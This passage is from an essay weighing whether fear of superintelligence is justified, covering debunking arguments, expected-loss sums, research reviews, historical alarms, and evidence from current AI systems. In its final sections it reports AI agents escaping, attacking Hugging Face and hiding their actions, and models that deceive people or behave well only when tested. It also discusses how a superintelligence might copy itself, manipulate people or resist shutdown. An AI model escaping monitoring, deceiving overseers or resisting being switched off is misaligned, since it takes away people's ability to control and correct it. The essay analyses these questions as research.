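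Some of the assumptions favour a moratorium. In the model, states that pause still get a superintelligence eventually, and it is always safe, whereas a real pause might last for decades or teach researchers nothing. The model also leaves out the problem of detecting cheating. Two members of the team have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition, but the appendix sets out the formulas, so sceptics can try their own numbers. The researchers have refuted the claim that a moratorium could never serve a state's interest, but they haven't shown that it does so now, and they acknowledge that competition still dominates.

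### Emergency powers and slow politics

If governments became frightened enough to act, they might give themselves powers that they later kept. An essay in the winter 2025 issue of New Humanist warned that "panics fade, but laws linger", and imagined AI experts dismissing judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries. It quoted a 2024 report on controlling the computing power used to train AI, which conceded that such controls could "entrench authoritarian regimes". History offers some support. During the First World War, Britain made pubs close in the afternoon, partly to keep munitions workers sober, and most pubs in England couldn't stay open all afternoon until 1988.

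So far, the secrecy has come mainly from intelligence officials, whereas ControlAI and Senator Sanders published their proposals where anyone could criticize them. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approved of it. The agency may well have made good decisions, but outsiders can't check them, and a company whose model it rejects may not be able to explain the delay to its customers.

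People who want faster action reply that the usual safeguards take time that governments may not have. Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but might not have as long to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. In 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". The response to the Hugging Face attack gives their argument some support. Congress held its hearing ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and by then a system that could copy itself to other computers might have spread too widely to shut down.

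Measures adopted quickly don't have to be permanent, however. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them. Legislators can act quickly once they are convinced, so Bengio's problem may be more their doubts about the danger than the pace of parliaments.

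An expiry date on an emergency power works best when the danger passes, as an epidemic usually does. Superintelligence would remain possible for as long as people had computers, so legislators would have to keep renewing any emergency power over it. Renewal would at least make ministers defend the power in public every few months. Nobody has asked the NSA to do the same for its reported reviews.

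## Does a social explanation show that the fear is mistaken?

Films, campaign money and rivalry with China help explain why people fear superintelligence and why governments respond as they do. Some critics conclude from this that there is little to fear. Logicians have long warned against this kind of inference, but a belief's origin sometimes does count against it.

### Causes and reasons

The German chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a dream about a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but experiments confirmed this one. Anyone who rejected it because of the dream would have committed the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief only by its origin. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because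 a study shows that voters demand it. The politician's motive doesn't make the position wrong.

How someone came to hold a belief can still affect whether they are justified in holding it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, imagines someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A person who learns that they got a belief this way should give it up unless they have other support for it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It has two premises: a certain cause explains why someone holds a belief, and that cause has no connection with whether the belief is true. If both premises hold, the person isn't justified in believing it, although it may still be true.

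McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, compares this to a car's fuel gauge. A driver believes the tank is full because the needle points to "full", then learns that the wire between the gauge and the tank has been cut. The driver should stop believing that the tank is full, but has no reason to think it is empty. The "full" reading would be evidence of an empty tank only if the gauge had been fitted backwards.

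Probability theory gives the same result. Suppose you put the chance that superintelligence is dangerous at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learn that many people are afraid of it. To update the odds, multiply them by

P(people are afraid, if it is dangerous) / P(people are afraid, if it is not)

If films would have made people equally afraid whether or not the danger was real, your estimate that it is real stays at 10 per cent. If people would be twice as likely to be afraid of a real danger, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 per cent. So a complete debunking would return your estimate to 10 per cent, not to zero.

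### What critics would have to show

*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that the origins of religious belief matter only because there is no incontrovertible evidence for God. Nobody has observed a superintelligence either, so it is fair to ask where the fear of one comes from. But the critics need more than a list of influences. As Kahane notes, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and this is no objection to relativity. The critics have to show that the suggested cause fully explains the belief, with no role for evidence. The cause also has to explain why the belief lasted, because someone who first worried about AI after watching *The Terminator* may since have read the technical arguments and found them convincing.

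The argument works best against people who have never considered the evidence and worry because everyone around them does, and less well against specialists whose views changed with the technology. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and that recent models had changed his mind. But Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute was warning about superintelligence when no AI system could hold a conversation, so its early warnings can't have been a response to what machines were doing.

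Critics also have to address the evidence that people rely on. McBrayer makes this point about a study's argument that belief in gods would be common whether or not gods existed. That undermines the claim that so many believers can't be wrong, but hardly any believers base their belief on that claim. The same objection applies to a campaigner who cites polls as evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but not to Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine will find most goals easier to reach if it stays switched on, because his argument doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

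Some critics make the bolder claim that predictions of technological doom are usually wrong, which would make them more like the backwards gauge. But the record depends on which predictions we count. People who announce the end of the world have a terrible record, but scientists who warn about a hazard in their own field have a much better one. In 1974, for example, chemists correctly warned that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Hinton's warning belongs to both groups. McBrayer calls the difficulty of choosing a group the generality problem, and some philosophers think it has no solution.

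### Explaining the sceptics

C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who at five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver grew up convinced that he didn't need to refute opponents and could just assume they were wrong and explain how they had become so silly.

Sociologists of science once tended to explain mistaken theories, such as phrenology, by prejudice or interest, and to think correct ones needed no explanation beyond their being correct. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a principle of symmetry, which requires the same kinds of explanation for true and false beliefs. Under this principle, anyone who explains fear of superintelligence by money and culture also has to look for money and culture behind the lack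 of fear.

Social explanations for doubt about AI risk are also easy to find. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists several causes of doubt among AI researchers. Their pay, share options and reputations depend on being free to develop AI, and they may fear that admitting a danger would lead to regulation or a ban. Most people underestimate their own chance of suffering harm. Some researchers may also dislike the thought of a machine outperforming them at work they are proud of, and so avoid information about it. Professional identity can affect critics outside the industry too, since a scholar who has spent years studying biased algorithms has a motive to think they are the important problem.

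Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who believes the risk is real, and he doesn't apply the method evenly. He compares doubters to people who deny climate change and says they contradict a consensus in the AI safety community. But few people join that community unless they already take the risk seriously, so agreement among its members is weak evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes the opposite accusation, that the idea of existential risk is mainly an "ideological distraction" from the power of a few technology companies. To his credit, he first argues that the evidence for the risk is poor, the step Bulver skipped.

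These explanations also prove less than their proponents hope. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio are now among the best-known people warning of extinction, while LeCun is among the best-known doubters. Their training and professional pride can hardly explain why they disagree. Employment might, because LeCun spent years at Meta while Hinton left Google, but that would not settle whether LeCun is right that machines have no built-in drive to survive.

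Symmetry also has a weakness. People are sometimes afraid because they have seen something dangerous, and a sociologist who ignored it would miss the best explanation for their fear. Part of the alarm in 2026 came from something AI agents had done. A good social explanation includes such events and also explains why people understood them as they did.

### Expected loss and the charge of disproportion

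Critics who call the alarm a moral panic have to show that it is disproportionate, and for that they need some estimate of the danger. The usual way to compare risks is to multiply the size of a loss by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is 1 in 100, the expected loss is

8,000,000,000 × 1/100 = 80,000,000 deaths

which is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, it is

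8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths

or about as many as die on the world's roads in two and a half days. The first figure is 10,000 times the second, so a response that would be negligent at one probability could be wildly excessive at the other.

Even the lower figure isn't trivial. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, eliminating a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be worth about $100 billion. Eliminating a 1 in 100 risk would be worth around nine times the world's annual output, which suggests that the method breaks down for losses this large. In practice, few measures would eliminate the risk. A law that reduced it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 would save 40 million expected lives, but even if the danger is real, a badly designed law could fail to reduce it at all.

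The obvious objection is that people make these probabilities up. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that such calculations are very common. One paper suggested that language models could help reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent, while another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think the numbers make guesses look objective and turn authors into "experts". Weather forecasters can check and correct their percentages every day, but nobody gets such feedback about extinction. Still, a government that does nothing is treating the chance as small enough to ignore, whether or not it gives a number.

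In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers raised a different objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, so even the faintest chance of it outweighs every other concern. They asked why people who accepted this reasoning about AI wouldn't stop all AI research or bomb data centres, and assumed that most researchers would recoil from the idea. The objection is a good one against anybody who treats extinction as infinitely bad. It has less force against the sums above, where the loss is finite and the answer depends heavily on the probability. A 1 in 100 chance is also not faint by ordinary standards, since people buy insurance against much less likely events.

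Ordinary people often don't weigh a threat by its probability. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked how much people would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. The shock was frightening enough that its likelihood hardly mattered. Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and fear of extinction is a likely example. If people would be about equally frightened by a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, we can't infer from the amount of public fear which is closer to the truth. But Sunstein also notes that people sometimes treat a small risk as if it were zero, so probability neglect could equally explain why some people aren't worried.

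### Hidden assumptions and weak replies

Bareis and colleagues examined the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates and narrowed the rest to 81 papers in English that were mainly about this risk. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

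Many papers defined AI as a rival to people and treated its victories in games and tests as signs of general ability. A considerable share linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often without evidence that a machine could have them. The papers seldom defined artificial general intelligence clearly. Most strikingly, almost none discussed the chips, electricity, money and political support that AI needs, so the machine seemed to improve without these resources. In one of the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and diminishing returns would slow any runaway improvement.

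The reviewers recommend that policymakers shift their attention from the worst imaginable outcome to the conditions it would depend on, such as who owns the infrastructure. They also list questions to ask of any paper on such an outcome, including whether its authors have a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. This advice is useful because someone who worries about an intelligence explosion ought to be able to say where the chips would come from.

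Their conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories goes further than their evidence. A bad argument for a claim doesn't make the claim false, and the argument about losing control doesn't assume that the machine is conscious. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases leave out part of the field and that much of the debate takes place in books and blogs. Much of the technical research on AI safety also appears first as preprints, outside journals. Bareis and colleagues mostly describe their findings with words such as "many", so readers can't tell how common each assumption was. They also ran their search nearly two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

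In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three such arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, wrote out the premises of each, and tested them. The first was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They found little evidence for it, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the surge in both investment and worry.

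The second argument is that AI endangers people only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so societies should work on those failings and needn't study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that some dangers may arise without anyone being careless, for instance when separate teams make harmless discoveries that become dangerous in combination. If that also counts as a human failing, then so does every accident with any technology, and the argument is no longer specific to AI. People might also have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most.

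The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building one. Richards and colleagues pointed out that AI relies on people for power stations, chips and data centres, and could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could copy itself, manipulate people and make itself too useful to switch off. They think it is more promising to stop before building one, but doubt that developers would recognise when to stop or agree to do so.

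Swoboda and colleagues' answer about the later chances relies heavily on defining superintelligence as outperforming people at nearly everything, which seems to imply that it will get round any obstacle. Intelligence alone doesn't generate electricity, though, and the point about power stations and chip factories deserves a fuller reply. They also say that they chose popular arguments and reconstructed them, so stronger ones may exist. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the question about interests that Bareis and colleagues recommend applies here too.

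Although one paper finds poor arguments for the danger and the other finds poor arguments against it, both could be right. We might expect poor arguments on both sides when people form strong opinions about a subject long before there is much to observe.

### What the two sides disagree about

If fear of superintelligence were mainly a matter of culture or temperament, we might expect the two sides to hold different values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested something close to this in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews up to March 2026 from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which has hosted many AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's argument into separate claims, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. They then used the models to look for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything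 else.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the remaining disagreements were about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects that good AI systems would protect people from bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

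Evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts and causes, but people with different values have to bargain. Koçak and colleagues worry that a dispute now mostly about forecasts could harden into one about identity. Democrats and Republicans have swapped positions in American polls on AI, which may be an early sign of that.

The study has limits. Podcast guests have reason to sound rational, and they may leave out motives they would rather not discuss or don't recognise. Social influences can also affect which forecast a person finds believable. The language models came from companies with a stake in the debate, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

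### Two alarms after which little happened

A danger that people prevented can look much like one that never existed, so history can be a poor guide to which dangers were real. In the 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and aircraft might fail. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the year 2000 problem had been a hoax.

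The other alarm was about mobile phones. In January 1993, a Florida man told the television interviewer Larry King that a phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. Shares in phone makers fell and newspapers printed warnings for years, but this alarm also faded.

Judging by the headlines alone, the two cases look the same, with frightening warnings followed by no disaster. To tell them apart, we have to look at what happened where nobody took precautions. Billions of people went on using mobile phones, and brain cancer rates did not rise to match. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization covered 63 studies and found no link.

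The year 2000 fault was real, though the spending to fix it may have been excessive. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Early in 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on repairs and suffered no catastrophe. That is a good reason to think that richer countries overspent, although those that spent less also relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

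Superintelligence would give us less evidence to compare. If a worldwide ban lasted until 2050 and nothing terrible happened, its supporters would say it had worked and its opponents would call it an expensive false alarm. A safe outcome without a ban wouldn't settle the argument either, because a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

Warnings also affect whether the predicted event happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Warnings about the year 2000 computer bug had the opposite effect, since people acted on them and made them look foolish. Jedlička complains that scenarios of AI slowly taking over usually leave out the possibility that the public might resist. Warnings about superintelligence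 could lead to better safeguards, or convince governments that the technology is so powerful that they have to get it first.

### Evidence about the machines themselves

Because hindsight may not be available, the best evidence will probably come from systems weaker than a superintelligence. In November 2025, El Louadi listed three things that sixty years of research had not produced: an AI system that kept improving itself, one with strategic awareness of its own, and a loss of control that was both lethal and impossible to correct. The list was useful because it identified what would count as evidence, but one of its supporting figures was weak. El Louadi noted that yearly gains on a well-known test of general knowledge had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but by then the best models were so close to full marks that they had little room to improve.

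A year later, the list needs revision. The table sets out four questions on which evidence could move either side.

| Question | Evidence by late 2026 | What should reassure the worried | What should worry the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up its own development? | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help | The speed-up levels off because chips or human judgement run short | Progress keeps accelerating while people do less of the work |
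| Do developers notice when agents escape? | OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Monitors quickly catch agents that outside testers have told to escape | Agents escape unnoticed again, despite better monitoring |
| Do models deceive people? | Researchers have seen models do so knowingly | Deception becomes rarer as models become more capable | More capable models deceive more, or hide it better |
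| Could machines do without people? | People still run the mines, power stations and chip factories | This remains true for decades | Machines build and supply data centres with little human help |

METR's estimate falls short of an intelligence explosion, because people still ran the research and the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks. But it is hard to reconcile with El Louadi's view that people supply all the important advances. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is still serious, although Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with relatively little computing, which suggests that hardware limits progress less than many people assumed.

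Evidence about deception is the hardest to interpret. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it, so a falling rate of deception could mean that models have become more honest or better at spotting tests. To tell which, researchers would need ways to check what a model is doing internally, or tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

The break-in at Hugging Face bears on the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy. People recovered from it, as LeCun would expect. But the agents escaped and hid what they had done, so Schmidt's confidence in 2016 that people would notice now looks less justified. Fair-minded sceptics should probably be more worried about control than they were before July, and fair-minded pessimists should admit that a failure of control was survivable, whatever either group thinks of *The Terminator*.
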